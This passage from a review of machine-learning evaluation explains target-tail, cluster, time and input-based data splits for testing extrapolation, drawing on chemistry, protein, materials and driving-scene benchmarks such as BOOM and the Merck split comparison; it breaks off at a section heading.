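ProteinNPT, another neural network, was the best method for unseen positions and the weakest of the trained models at combining substitutions. The contrast is even sharper for plain linear regression, which learns one coefficient for each substitution and so cannot rank variants made only of substitutions absent from its training data. Yet it did well on the regime split, because the effects of two substitutions mostly add up. It is therefore a reasonable choice for an engineer who plans to combine known substitutions, but not for one who plans to alter new sites.

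The low scores in the last row are at least partly due to the test cases themselves. Two of the methods predict from physics or evolutionary records and never train on the measurements, so the missing high-scoring training examples cannot have affected them. They still did worse on the score split than on the others. Gelman and colleagues suggest that the ways to break a protein differ from the ways to improve it, and that these two methods mostly detect whether a variant works at all.

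One protein, GB1, was an exception, with rank correlations of at least 0.55 for every trained model and above 0.7 for both versions of METL. Gelman and colleagues had used GB1 while developing their method. They warn that the GB1 results may be optimistic, although they drew new splits for the final tests.

The researchers also tested METL in the laboratory. After training it on 64 variants of a fluorescent protein, they used it to design 20 new variants with five or ten substitutions each. All ten designs built from substitutions in the training data glowed, as did six of the ten built only from unseen substitutions. None was brighter than the natural protein. The sample is small, but the results fit those from the splits, where models predicted new combinations much better than improvements.

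### Size and single inputs

Models are often most needed for large cases, because these are hard to measure or compute. But splitting data by size usually makes the training and test sets differ in other ways too. *Where the Error Lives* (2026) describes a split that trains on molecules with at most 20 atoms and tests on those with at least 23. In a sample of the data, the median number of atoms rose from 17 in the training set to 23 in the test set. The median gap between the highest filled and lowest empty electron energy levels also rose, from 6.43 to 8.10 eV. If a model does badly on this test, the cause could be the molecules' size, their larger energy gaps, or both.

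How far a held-out tail extends beyond the training data also depends on the unit of measurement. *How Far Can You Grow?* (2026) tests models that generate the structures of small particles. The training particles have radii between 8 and 28 ångströms, and the extrapolation tests use radii of 6, 7, 29 and 30. The largest test particle has a radius only 7% larger than that of the largest training particle, but it has 24% more atoms because the number of atoms grows with the cube of the radius. The paper also withholds six radii from inside the training range, so an evaluator can see how much of the error comes from an unseen radius and how much from going beyond the range.

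Sometimes size is itself the property that the model must predict. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) includes a task in which models predict a molecule's weight from counts of 12 kinds of atom, with every molecule above 600 daltons (the unit of molecular weight) held out. The weight is a weighted sum of the counts, so a model that finds this sum will extrapolate perfectly, as the fitted line did for y = 2x. This does not show that the model would extrapolate on a property with no such formula.

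A split by structure can also unintentionally become a split by size. Researchers who identify molecules from mass spectra commonly link every pair that differs by less than a fixed amount, and keep each linked group on one side of the split. They set that amount when their library held 29,000 molecules. In *Critical Mass*, Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to today's 227,690 molecules and found that one group contained 95.5% of them, which leaves at most 4.5% for the test set. A fixed difference is stricter for large molecules than for small ones, so large molecules are more likely to remain outside the main group. A held-out molecule was heavier than a training molecule 88.1% of the time.

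### Unfamiliar structure

Drug researchers most often hold out structures with a scaffold split, the division by core structure that Ferri and García-Gómez used. But two scaffolds can differ by only one atom, as benzene and pyridine do. The cores of vorinostat and pyroxamide also count as different scaffolds, although the two drug molecules resemble each other and inhibit the enzyme HDAC6 about equally strongly.

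Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, measured how much difference the grouping makes. They used 33,118 molecules that the US National Cancer Institute had tested on 60 lines of cancer cells. Each model predicted how strongly a molecule slows a cell line's growth. They divided the molecules into seven parts by four different methods and, for each method, held out each part in turn.

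Guo and colleagues used random splits, scaffold splits and two clustering methods. Butina clustering groups molecules directly by the substructures they share. The other method uses UMAP to compress each molecule's long list of substructures into a few coordinates that keep similar molecules close together, then clusters the molecules by those coordinates. For each test molecule, they found the most similar training molecule and scored the pair from 0 (no substructures in common) to 1 (the same substructures).

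| Split | Average similarity to the nearest training molecule |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 |
| Scaffold | 0.625 |
| Butina clusters | 0.417 |
| UMAP clusters | 0.375 |

Each model's score was its hit rate, the share of its 100 top-ranked molecules that were strongly active. This measure suits a laboratory that can test only 100 candidates. On a breast cancer cell line, the random forest had a hit rate of 97% under the random split and 43% under the UMAP split. The hit rate of GEM, a neural network pretrained on 20 million molecules, fell from 94% to 67%.

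The ranking also reversed across the 60 cell lines. The random forest had the highest median hit rate under random and Butina splits. Under the UMAP split, GEM had the highest, and the random forest did no better than linear regression. Butina and UMAP clusters differ by only 0.04 in average similarity, yet GEM's median hit rate was about twice as high under Butina. Similarity to the nearest training molecule evidently does not account for everything that makes a split hard.

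Guo and colleagues call the UMAP split the most realistic because commercial screening libraries are far more varied than the institute's collection. That is a reasonable argument for a harder test, but they did not compare any of the four scores with hit rates in a new screening campaign. GEM's advantage may depend on its pretraining. It was pretrained on 20 million molecules from one of these libraries, without activity measurements, so structures that were new to the random forest may not have been new to GEM.

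An evaluator can hold out the edge of the collection instead of whole clusters from anywhere in it. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) ranks groups of molecules by how far they lie from the centre of the data and how few neighbours they have, and tests on the outermost 20%. This tail split uses only the molecules' structure, so the test molecules can have ordinary or extreme target values.

The same problem arises with images. VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, contains 10,209 frames from 288 video sequences, and a random split puts nearly identical neighbouring frames into both training and test sets. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) kept each sequence whole and then grouped sequences that looked alike, which removed 98.5% of the near-duplicates. Their split imitates flying the drone over a place it has not filmed before.

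### Later dates

A time split reproduces the order in which data arrive. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) says it gives the most realistic estimate of performance in future use. A time split also keeps near-copies on the same side if they came from one experiment and entered the records together. *Machine learning for RNA-targeting drug design* (2025) recommends it where a similarity split would be too strict, for instance when researchers will use a model on new members of a family already in its training data. But a time split needs dates, and *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) notes that many data sets have none.

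A time split can also hold out a tail of the target values. Sugiura and Mizoguchi trained models on alloys in a 2018 release of the Materials Project, a public database, and tested them on alloys added by 2021. Formation energies reached 1.575 eV per atom in the older data and 4.416 in the newer data. CGCNN, one of the models, had an error of 0.332 on new alloys within the old range and 2.778 on those above it, for an overall error of 0.876.

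These three figures imply that about 9% of the new alloys lay above the old range, and that these alloys produced about 87% of the total squared error. The overall score therefore mostly measures extrapolation to high energies. It would badly mislead a developer interested in stable alloys, which have low energies, so that developer should report the two ranges separately.

Some evidence suggests that time splits also change which models look best. In *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), a network called AttentiveFP ranked near the bottom on most tasks with scaffold splits, but first on one task with a time split and second on another. However, the two kinds of split used different data sets, so the data could account for the change.

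### Fifteen splits checked against later compounds

Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026), in *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*, made a fairer comparison by running fifteen splitting methods on the same data and checking each against results for compounds tested later. They used fifteen data sets released by the drug company Merck, with between 2,092 and 49,794 compounds each. In every set, Merck had separated roughly the last quarter of the compounds it tested. The researchers kept these aside and split only the earlier compounds.

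From each data set they drew 25 overlapping samples of the earlier compounds. Every splitting method divided every sample into a training part of about 80% and a test part of about 20%. They then trained boosted decision trees with fixed settings on the training part and scored them on both the test part and the later compounds. If S is the score, the optimism of a split is

Δ = S(test part) − S(later compounds).

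A positive Δ means the split made the model look better than it later proved to be. The table gives median values of Δ for rank correlation.

| Type of split | Methods | How it forms the test part | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennard–Stone type | 4 | Spreads the training compounds over the whole range and tests on those left in the interior | +0.17 to +0.22 |
| Diversity-based | 3 | Picks test compounds that are far apart or far from the training compounds | About +0.11 |
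| Whole clusters | 4 | Holds out entire clusters | About +0.02 for the two best, k-means and k-medoids |
| Stratified clusters | 3 | Takes a share of every cluster | In between |
| Random | 1 | Picks by chance | In between |

SPXY, a Kennard–Stone type method, gave the most optimistic estimates, at +0.22. Random splits ranked in the middle for accuracy of the estimate, and the paper's statistical test found no significant difference between them and either the best or the worst methods. The families of methods ranked in broadly the same order on all eleven of the study's scores, and replacing the fixed model with a tuned one barely changed the results.

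The distance between test and training compounds may explain why. The whole clusters held out for testing lay about as far from the training compounds as the later compounds did, or farther, while the test sets chosen by the Kennard–Stone methods lay much closer. A cluster split with much finer or coarser clusters might therefore do worse.

A median near zero also hides large errors on individual data sets. The k-means estimate was off by more than 0.10 in 7 of the 15 data sets, compared with 13 for SPXY. The k-means estimates were too high for some data sets and too low for others, so the errors largely cancelled across data sets, but they can't cancel for a developer who has only one.

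The splits also gave the models different training data, which affected how well they predicted the later compounds. The Kennard–Stone methods led to the best predictions because their training sets covered the widest range. The effect was small, with a spread of about 0.09 across all fifteen methods and 0.02 between SPXY and k-means. A developer who retrains on all the data before release can ignore it.

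The best-calibrated splits were no better than the others for choosing a model. In a separate experiment, Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira tuned five kinds of model on each training part, picked the best, and checked whether it was also the best on the later compounds. Among the splits, SPXY ranked near the top and k-means came last, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. When the researchers limited each sample to 150 compounds, the selected model did worse on average than the best alternative under every split.

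Their explanation is that an easy test can inflate every model's score without changing the ranking. But they describe selecting the winner by cross-validation within the training part, without using the held-out test part. The experiment therefore shows how the choice of training compounds affects selection. It does not directly test whether scores on whole held-out clusters would pick the right model. The reversal in the study by Guo and colleagues suggests that the held-out part can matter a great deal.

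None of the fifteen methods was a target-tail split, so the study gives no figure for how far a score on the top tenth of activities would differ from later performance. SPXY comes closest because it considers measured activity as well as structure, but it works in the opposite direction, putting widely spread compounds into training and leaving the interior for testing.

Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira recommend whole-cluster splits as the default, but they note that all their data concern drug discovery and that the order in which one company tested its compounds may not reflect the new data others will encounter. They could not test scaffold splits because Merck did not release the molecular structures. They used ten clusters for most of the clustering methods regardless of data set size, and don't know how another number would change the results.

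### Splits with a purpose

In the Merck comparison, success means predicting performance on the compounds tested next, but other users want to know other things. In *Challenging Reaction Prediction Models to Generalize to Novel Chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish objective-driven splits from data-driven splits. For an objective-driven split, the evaluator decides what the model is for and withholds whatever would be missing in that use. For a data-driven split, the evaluator picks a feature of the inputs, such as molecular weight, and divides the data by it.

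They applied the first approach to a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients, using reactions from patents. For a chemist checking reactions similar to known ones, the main danger is that a single patent often lists many variations on one reaction, and a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. The model's top prediction was right 65% of the time under a random split, 58% when they kept each patent's reactions on the same side of the split, and 55% when they did the same for each author's reactions.

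To show chemists how a model's accuracy changes over time, researchers trained a series of models on equal amounts of data from reactions up to different years. Each model was less accurate on reactions from after its last training year, and its accuracy kept falling as the gap grew, partly because chemists adopt new reactions. The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction dates from 1994, and the model trained on patents up to 1996 had only one example in its training data. It predicted 5.2% of a test set of these reactions correctly, while models with later cut-offs and many more examples got over 60%.

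Bradshaw and colleagues withheld whole reaction types to imitate the discovery of a new kind of reaction. They also trained a comparison model on 1,000 examples of the withheld type, to distinguish reactions that are hard to extrapolate to from reactions that are hard for any model. For the Heck reaction, which joins two carbon atoms, accuracy was 7% without examples and 63% with them. When they ignored the spatial arrangement of the product's atoms, the figures rose to 17% and 85%, so some of both models' errors were only in that arrangement.

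The errors on another withheld type had a simpler cause. The same addition happens twice in these reactions, and the model usually stopped after the first. It got 4.5% right, while the comparison model got 91.1%. Feeding its first answer back in as a new ingredient raised its accuracy to 49.7%. The model had learned much of the chemistry, but not that chemists record the two additions as a single reaction.

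The comparison model would be just as useful with a tail split. An evaluator could return some of the extreme cases to the training set, retrain, and test both models on the rest of the tail. If the retrained model also does badly, as might well happen with the improved proteins, the low score is not mainly due to a failure to extrapolate.

Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that no single split is best, even for one purpose. A time split tests new reaction types and new ingredients together. Withholding one reaction type isolates the change in type but ignores the order in which chemists discovered the reactions. If they discovered types A, B and C in that order, a model tested on B will have trained on C, which nobody knew about when B was new.

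A target-tail split makes most sense when the developer's objective is to find values outside the range of the existing data, for example a polymer that withstands more heat than any in the collection. A developer who expects ordinary values from unfamiliar molecules should hold out whole clusters or families of molecules instead.

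## Cutting the tail and building the data sets

A target-tail split consists of four sets: the tail, an ordinary test set for comparison, a validation set for choosing the model's settings, and a training set. The order in which the evaluator builds them matters because an early mistake can leak information about the tail into the training data.

### The procedure

1. Choose the tail and the quantile before fitting any model. An evaluator who tries several cuts first can end up with the one that flatters a favoured model.
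2. Remove duplicates, and merge repeated measurements of the same input into one target value. Otherwise noise can put one copy above the cut and another below it.
3. Rank the cases by target and set aside every case beyond the quantile. Keep cases with exactly the same value on the same side.
4. Draw an ordinary test set at random from the remainder.
5. Draw a validation set at random from what is left, and keep the rest for training.
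6. Fit all preprocessing, such as scaling and the selection of input variables, on the training set alone. Then apply it unchanged to the other sets.
7. Train the model and score it on both test sets.

For a pool of 10,000 distinct cases with the top tenth withheld, the sets might have these sizes:

| Set | How the evaluator picks it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tail test set | Every target above the 0.9 quantile | 1,000 |
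| Ordinary test set | At random from the other 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Validation set | A random tenth of the remaining 8,000 | 800 |
| Training set | Everything else | 7,200 |

Step 6 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the training targets run from 0 to 60, the tail reaches 100, and the evaluator wants to rescale the targets to run from 0 to 1. Dividing by 100, the maximum of the whole pool, puts the top of the training range at 0.6, so a network whose output can't exceed 1 can still produce every value in the tail. Dividing by 60 puts the tail between 1 and 1.67, outside that network's range. Only the second scaling gives a fair test, because a developer searching for a record value wouldn't know the record in advance.

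The ordinary test set measures how well the same model predicts unseen cases inside its training range. A tail error of 20 is unremarkable if the error on the ordinary test set is 18, but alarming if that error is 2. Even a large difference may not come entirely from extrapolation. A comparison model retrained on part of the tail, as described earlier, can help show how much of it does.

### How far out to cut

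Moving the cut further out keeps more cases for training but leaves fewer to test on. If the errors on individual tail cases have a standard deviation of s and the cases are independent, the average error over n cases has a standard error of s/√n. The table applies this to the pool of 10,000. Its last column gives how far beyond the cut the tail cases lie on average, in standard deviations of the target, assuming the targets are normally distributed.

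| Share withheld | Tail cases | Cases left | Standard error of the average tail error | Average distance beyond the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.020s | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.032s | 0.47 |
| 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 0.045s | 0.42 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 0.100s | 0.34 |

The tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly that most cases beyond a far cut lie just beyond it. A more extreme cut therefore does not move the test cases further from the training data, and an evaluator who wants a harder test may have to withhold more of the data. For targets with heavier tails, such as flood sizes, a more extreme cut can move the test cases further away.

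A conclusion drawn from a small tail can also depend on a few cases. In *Using Deep Graph Neural Networks Improves Physics-Based Hydration Free Energy Predictions*, Elder and Onufriev (2025) predicted the energy change when a molecule dissolves in water. They withheld the 80 molecules with the largest absolute energies from a collection of 642. After they dropped molecules with unreliable measurements, 68 remained in the tail.

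Their best neural network had a typical error of 1.01 kcal/mol on a test set that matched the training range, and 6.01 on the tail. When networks instead learned to correct the predictions of physics models, the tail errors were between 1.9 and 3.1. In a few combinations, the correction made the physics model slightly worse. But every correction was an improvement after the researchers excluded six molecules that share one ring structure and make up less than a tenth of the test set.

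### One tail or two

Withholding both tails makes sense when both ends matter to the user. If the evaluator still withholds a tenth of the 10,000 cases in total, each end gets only 500, and the standard error of its score is about 40% higher than for a single tail of 1,000. The two ends also need separate scores, since one may be much harder than the other. Someone looking for a polymer that withstands more heat has no reason to withhold the polymers that soften at the lowest temperatures, and would lose useful training data by doing so.

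A cut on absolute values can select examples from only one tail, even though it applies to both. The energies that Elder and Onufriev studied run from −25.5 to +3.4, so the molecules with the largest absolute values all have negative energies.

### A quantile or a density threshold

Instead of ranking the values, an evaluator can withhold the rarest ones. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, estimate how densely the known target values crowd around each value y with the formula

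p(y) = (1/nh) Σ K((y − yᵢ)/h).

Here y₁ to yₙ are the known values, K is a bell-shaped curve and h sets its width. Each known value contributes a small bump, and p(y) is high where many bumps overlap. The evaluator then withholds the cases with the lowest p(y).

If the values form one symmetric peak, a density threshold takes about the same number from each end. If the distribution is skewed, it takes more from the longer tail. Antoniuk and colleagues chose the method because it also handles distributions with several peaks. With two peaks, however, some of the withheld values may come from the valley between them, where the model has training values on both sides. A quantile suits a developer who wants to beat the best known value, while a density threshold suits someone interested in rare values of any kind. A density threshold also requires choosing h, which can change which cases count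 as rare.

### Gaps and repeated cuts

The first cases beyond a cut differ little from the last ones below it. An evaluator can discard the cases just below the cut so that every test case lies some distance beyond the training range. In the pool of 10,000, withholding the top 10% and discarding the next 5% would leave 8,500 cases for training, 500 fewer than without the gap. The split by molecular size described earlier left such a gap.

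In Elder and Onufriev's plots for the dissolved molecules, the network corrected many poor physics predictions just beyond the cut. Further out, it improved predictions for some molecules and worsened them for others. A single average over the tail combines these near and far results.

Making several cuts can show how the error grows with distance from the training data. The evaluator keeps the same extreme cases as the test set and lowers the top of the training range with each cut. In the earlier example where y = 2x, suppose the test set is x = 96 to 100. The copier, which repeats the nearest training target, has an average error of 6 when the training data end at 95, 26 when they end at 85 and 46 when they end at 75. The fitted line has an error of zero each time.

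Lower cuts also leave fewer training cases, which alone could raise the error. To rule this out, the evaluator can train on the same number of cases each time, for example 6,000 drawn at random from below each cut. Every model then trains on less data than is available, and the evaluator has to train one model per cut. Training once and reporting the error separately for successive bands of the tail takes less compute, but each band has fewer test cases.

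### How BOOM applies the method

The most extensive use of this construction in chemistry is BOOM (benchmarks for out-of-distribution molecular property predictions), which Antoniuk and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. It has ten tasks, each with its own split. Eight use properties from QM9, a database of about 134,000 small organic molecules. The other two use the density and heat of formation of 10,206 molecules that chemists have made. All the target values are calculated, so they contain no laboratory measurement noise.

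For each QM9 property, the researchers withheld the 10% of molecules whose property values had the lowest estimated density. For typical properties, these molecules lie in the two tails of the distribution. They then drew another 10% at random from the remaining molecules as an ordinary test set and trained on the rest. In the smaller collection, they withheld the 1,000 molecules with the rarest values and used a random 5% as the ordinary test set. They tested 15 models in more than 150 combinations of model and task, and trained each one three times.

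No model did well in the tails on every task. GotenNet, a neural network that takes the positions of a molecule's atoms in space as input, did best overall. It had the lowest tail error on seven of the ten tasks, but its tail errors averaged about three times its ordinary errors.

The results behind that average vary widely. The second column of the table below shows GotenNet's tail error divided by its ordinary error. The third shows what Antoniuk and colleagues call binned R², which measures how closely the predictions follow the true values within each tail, with 1 being perfect. They score the two tails separately because the distance between the tails would otherwise inflate R².

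| Property | Tail error ÷ ordinary error | Binned R² in the tails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Spatial extent of the electrons | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Heat capacity | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Highest filled electron level | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| Gap between filled and empty levels | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| Heat of formation | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Lowest empty electron level | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| Polarizability | 3.3 | 0.77 |
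| Density | 5.1 | 0.95 |
| Dipole moment | 6.8 | 0.11 |

The two measures often give conflicting results. GotenNet's error for density was five times as large in the tails, but it still ranked the extreme molecules in nearly the right order. For the gap between electron levels, the error grew less, but the ranking was almost random. The density predictions would be more useful to a chemist choosing which molecules to make first.

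### Where models extrapolated and where they flattened out

Some models came close to their ordinary accuracy on heat of formation, density, heat capacity and zero-point energy. For all of these but density, this may be because a model can learn the contributions of a molecule's parts and keep adding them beyond the training range, as a model of molecular weight can. Heat capacity and zero-point energy tend to grow with the size of a molecule, and the heats of formation in this collection were calculated by adding up contributions from groups of atoms.

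None of the 15 models did well on the dipole moment or the three properties involving electron levels. Antoniuk and colleagues suggest this is because no model receives explicit information about a molecule's electrons.

An ordinary test can miss large differences in how models perform in the tails. For heat capacity, the random forest had an R² of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and GotenNet had 0.998. In the tails, the random forest, whose predictions can never leave the range of its training targets, scored 0.01, while GotenNet scored 0.99.

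For many of the models that failed, a plot of predicted against true values formed an S, following the diagonal through the training range and levelling off at both ends. These models grouped the extreme molecules together but could not predict values beyond the training range. *S1-Omni* (2026) reports a similar narrowing of predictions in a model built for many kinds of scientific data, tested on BOOM's QM9 splits. For the spatial extent of the electrons, the model's predictions rose too slowly with the true values. For other properties, its predictions did not preserve the order of the true values within the tails.

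Flattened predictions don't show how extreme a molecule is, but they can still be useful in a search. If a model reliably picks out the extreme molecules, a chemist can calculate the true properties of its top candidates, add the results to the training data and repeat. Antoniuk and colleagues cite earlier work in which three such rounds reduced prediction error by 83%.

Regression Transformer failed in a way that had little to do with chemistry. It generates its predictions digit by digit, and in the tails it sometimes produced strings such as "00913" when the true value was 0.913. Its typical error on heat of formation exceeded two million in the tails, compared with about 22 on the ordinary test set. An evaluator who averaged errors across models without looking at individual predictions would mistake this for a failure to extrapolate.

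BOOM also includes a smaller test on 4,200 laboratory measurements of how molecules divide between water and an oily solvent. The error of Chemprop, a widely used network that works from a molecule's atoms and bonds, rose from 0.46 to 1.05, and the random forest's rose from 0.55 to 1.58.

### Pretraining, tuning and adding extreme cases

Developers often pretrain chemical models on large collections of molecules written as text, by hiding parts of each molecule and training the model to fill them in. Antoniuk and colleagues compared three such models with versions trained without this step. Judged only on the ordinary test sets, pretraining looked clearly worthwhile, reducing the average error by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer. But it made almost no difference to the average error in the tails, and binned R² fell by 39% for ChemBERTa and 53% for MoLFormer.

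Pretraining on a related property worked better. The researchers trained Chemprop on one QM9 property for all the molecules, and then on a second property for only the molecules in that property's training set. Tail predictions improved whenever the two properties were strongly correlated, and got much worse when the correlation was below 0.35. This is a weaker test of extrapolation, though, because the first stage included the tail molecules, and a closely correlated property largely indicates which molecules are extreme. The result applies only to developers who can obtain data on a related property for the new molecules.

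Tuning helped on only a few tasks. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for Chemprop on each task and kept the one with the lowest tail error. The error fell by 60% for density, 50% for zero-point energy and 23% for heat of formation, but the models still could not predict far beyond the training range. These gains are best cases because the researchers chose the settings using the same tail on which they reported the error, so a developer would need a second tail for tuning.

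Adding extreme molecules to the training data worked better. Antoniuk and colleagues kept 5,000 tail molecules for testing and added up to 5,000 others to the training set. Chemprop's tail error fell on seven of the eight QM9 properties, and the improvement was sizeable even when the added molecules made up about 4% of the data. The lack of extreme examples therefore caused at least part of the original error on those seven. The exception was the dipole moment, which depends on how charge is arranged in space. Chemprop doesn't receive the atoms' positions, so more examples may not be enough.

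### Keeping what a model learned in pretraining

*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused BOOM's QM9 splits to study fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a new property. The model had been pretrained to predict the energies of molecules and materials and the forces on their atoms. Fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole network, and the researchers suspected that this erased useful knowledge. They therefore tried a multi-task version that kept training the network on energies and forces while it learned the new property.

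They measured each method's average improvement over the same network trained from scratch. The third method froze the pretrained network and trained only a new output stage.

| Method | Change in accuracy on the ordinary test sets | Change in accuracy in the tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.8% better | 5.6% better |
| Frozen network with a new output stage | 37% worse | 7.8% better |
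| Multi-task fine-tuning | 17.3% better | 17.1% better |

Ordinary and multi-task fine-tuning look equally good on the ordinary test sets, and multi-task fine-tuning does better only on the tails. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of molecules before and after training on the lowest empty electron level. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the representations of tail molecules much further than those of ordinary molecules (6.54 versus 3.75 on their distance measure). With multi-task fine-tuning, the figures were 1.97 and 1.49.

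The choice of practice data mattered too. The main experiments used energies and forces for organic molecules, which resemble those in QM9. When data on inorganic materials were used instead, accuracy on the ordinary test sets changed little, but tail errors on the three electron-level properties rose by about 20% on average, making them worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method closes the generalization gap, by which they mean that it improved tail and ordinary predictions by about the same percentage. The tail errors were still larger. For the highest filled electron level, the error was 0.0134 in the tails and 0.0021 inside the range. For the dipole moment, it was 2.087 in the tails and 0.278 inside the range, and the tail error was no better than with training from scratch.

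Their results also show that ranking models by the ratio of tail error to ordinary error can be misleading. The multi-task model had a lower tail error than GotenNet on seven of the eight QM9 properties. But its tail error averaged 4.3 times its ordinary error across the eight, compared with 2.8 for GotenNet, because its ordinary error was so much lower.

The same study includes tests that withhold materials with rare target values without withholding a tail. In one, the researchers took the materials in the sparsest regions of the target's distribution, sorted them into 50 clusters and picked one from each. They then tested on one of these 50 at a time and trained on everything else, including the other rare materials. For all three properties, the multi-task model's error was lower than on a random split. On the refractive index, it was 0.179 against 0.264. More training data may explain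 part of this difference, but the test left many extreme values in the training set, so it hardly tested extrapolation.

### Reaction barriers

The speed of a chemical reaction depends largely on the height of the energy barrier that the starting materials must cross. *ChemTorch* (De Landsheere, Zamyatin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for training and testing reaction models, compares several ways of splitting nearly 12,000 reactions. Each split uses 80% of the reactions for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table gives the average error in predicted barrier height, in kcal/mol, for a network that works from the bonds that change and one that works from the positions of the atoms.

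| What they held out | Bond-based network | Position-based network |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 4.10 | 2.54 |
| The smallest molecules | 2.84 | 1.85 |
| Unfamiliar core structures in the starting materials | 4.40 | 2.94 |
| The largest molecules | 5.67 | 3.52 |
| Unfamiliar patterns of bond changes | 5.88 | 3.43 |
| The lowest barriers | 23.73 | 21.79 |
| The highest barriers | 30.85 | 23.59 |

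Extreme barriers caused far more trouble than unfamiliar structures or large molecules. The position-based network failed on them even though the researchers gave it the exact arrangement of the atoms at the top of the barrier, which takes a lot of computation to find and which a chemist would not normally have. This information improved the network's accuracy but did not enable it to extrapolate.

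Most of the errors in the tails were also similar in size. For the lowest barriers, the bond-based network's root-mean-square error was 25.41, only slightly above its average error of 23.73. The gap would have been larger if the network had predicted some of these barriers well and others badly. We would expect errors of similar size if the predictions stopped near the edge of the training range.

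The errors may partly reflect a gap between the training and test barriers. De Landsheere and colleagues sorted the reactions by barrier height before splitting them. If they then cut the sorted list in order, the tenth used for validation lies between the training and test reactions, so every test barrier is some distance beyond the training range. An evaluator should allow for this gap when comparing these errors with those from a split without one.

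The study's four models ranked in the same order on every split. A developer who only wanted to pick the best one could have used the random split, but would not have learned how badly that model does on extreme barriers.

### Cutting on an input

The same procedure works with an input column instead of the target. In *Causal Structural Hypothesis Testing and Data Generation Models*, Jiang, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2022) cut one column at its 25% or 75% quantile, trained on the larger side and tested on the smaller. They used this to test whether a model generalizes better if its developers specify which variables influence which others. Their main example is a simulated pendulum that casts a shadow, where the physics determines the correct diagram of influences.

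| Model | Test error, random split | Training error, input split | Test error, input split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.02 | 0.04 | 10.27 |
| Network with the correct diagram built in | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The ordinary network was slightly better on the random split but about 40 times worse beyond the cut, and this failure didn't show in its training error. The example favours the second network because the researchers knew the true diagram. They also tried two possible diagrams on records of patients with head injuries from falls, where nobody knows the right one. The test errors were 0.035 and 0.025, a much less decisive difference, and a single cut can't establish which diagram is correct.

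Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating the test on as many columns and at as many quantiles as the data and available computing allow. A pool with ten columns and cuts at both quantiles requires training 20 models. Withholding a quarter of the cases each time is also a substantial loss of training data when the data set is small.

Including a linear model in the comparison helps show whether a more complicated model's extra flexibility improves predictions beyond the training range. *Engression* (2023) tested a new method on data from climate science, biology, public health and other fields, with every test input outside the range of the training inputs. The new method predicted best overall, but linear models often came second, ahead of ordinary neural networks and a version of the random forest. The paper suggests that real relationships may be close to linear just beyond the training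 range.

Cutting on an input can also shift the target, as with the split by molecular size. *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions* (2023) divided molecules by weight because larger molecules tend to bind more strongly. An evaluator can check for such a shift by comparing the target distributions on the two sides of the cut.

### Driving scenes

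Some inputs, such as a recording of traffic at a junction, have no column of values whose tail can be cut. For driving scenes, *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses two functions instead. The first reduces each scene to a description, which can be a single number, and the second uses that description to decide which scenes to withhold. An evaluator can change what the test measures by replacing the first function, without collecting new data.

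The researchers applied this to models that predict where road users will go next, using about 45,000 scenes from a public collection recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. In one benchmark, each scene has a safety score that rises when other road users' paths threaten to cross the car's. The researchers withheld the 15% of scenes with the highest scores, then used 70% of the total for training and the remaining 15% for validation.

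A model may make six predictions for each scene, and the final error is the distance between the true end point and the closest predicted one. Averaged over five models, this error was 0.6% higher in the test scenes than in the validation scenes under a uniform random split. In the safety benchmark it was 11% higher, and the rate of predicted collisions was 26% higher. Using validation scores for the familiar scenes can slightly overstate how well the models do on them, but the random split used validation scores too and showed almost no gap.

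A second benchmark withholds the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, meaning road users that do not affect what the car should do. The final error was 21% higher there, but the cause is less clear because Navarro and colleagues also removed the background road users from the withheld scenes before testing, to see whether the predictions would stay the same. The test scenes therefore differ from the training scenes in two ways. The rate of predicted collisions fell by 22%, perhaps partly because there were fewer road users to hit.

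Navarro and colleagues warn that a weak model may lose little accuracy because its accuracy was low to begin with. They therefore report one score for how a model compares with a simple baseline and another for how well it keeps its own accuracy when the scenes change. In the safety benchmark, the predicted collision rate of a small model called AutoBot rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%. The larger Wayformer's rate rose by only 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%, but was still higher than AutoBot's. The researchers trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

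## Checking that the held-out cases are distant

A held-out case can still be easy to predict if the training set contains similar cases. For example, withholding every magnesium compound leaves the calcium compounds in training, and calcium bonds in much the same way. A target-tail split can also leave close neighbours in training, as with the layered compounds that shared a host. A good score on such a split shows only that the model interpolates well. Evaluators should measure how far the held-out cases lie from the training data, preferably before they see any scores.

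### Three checks

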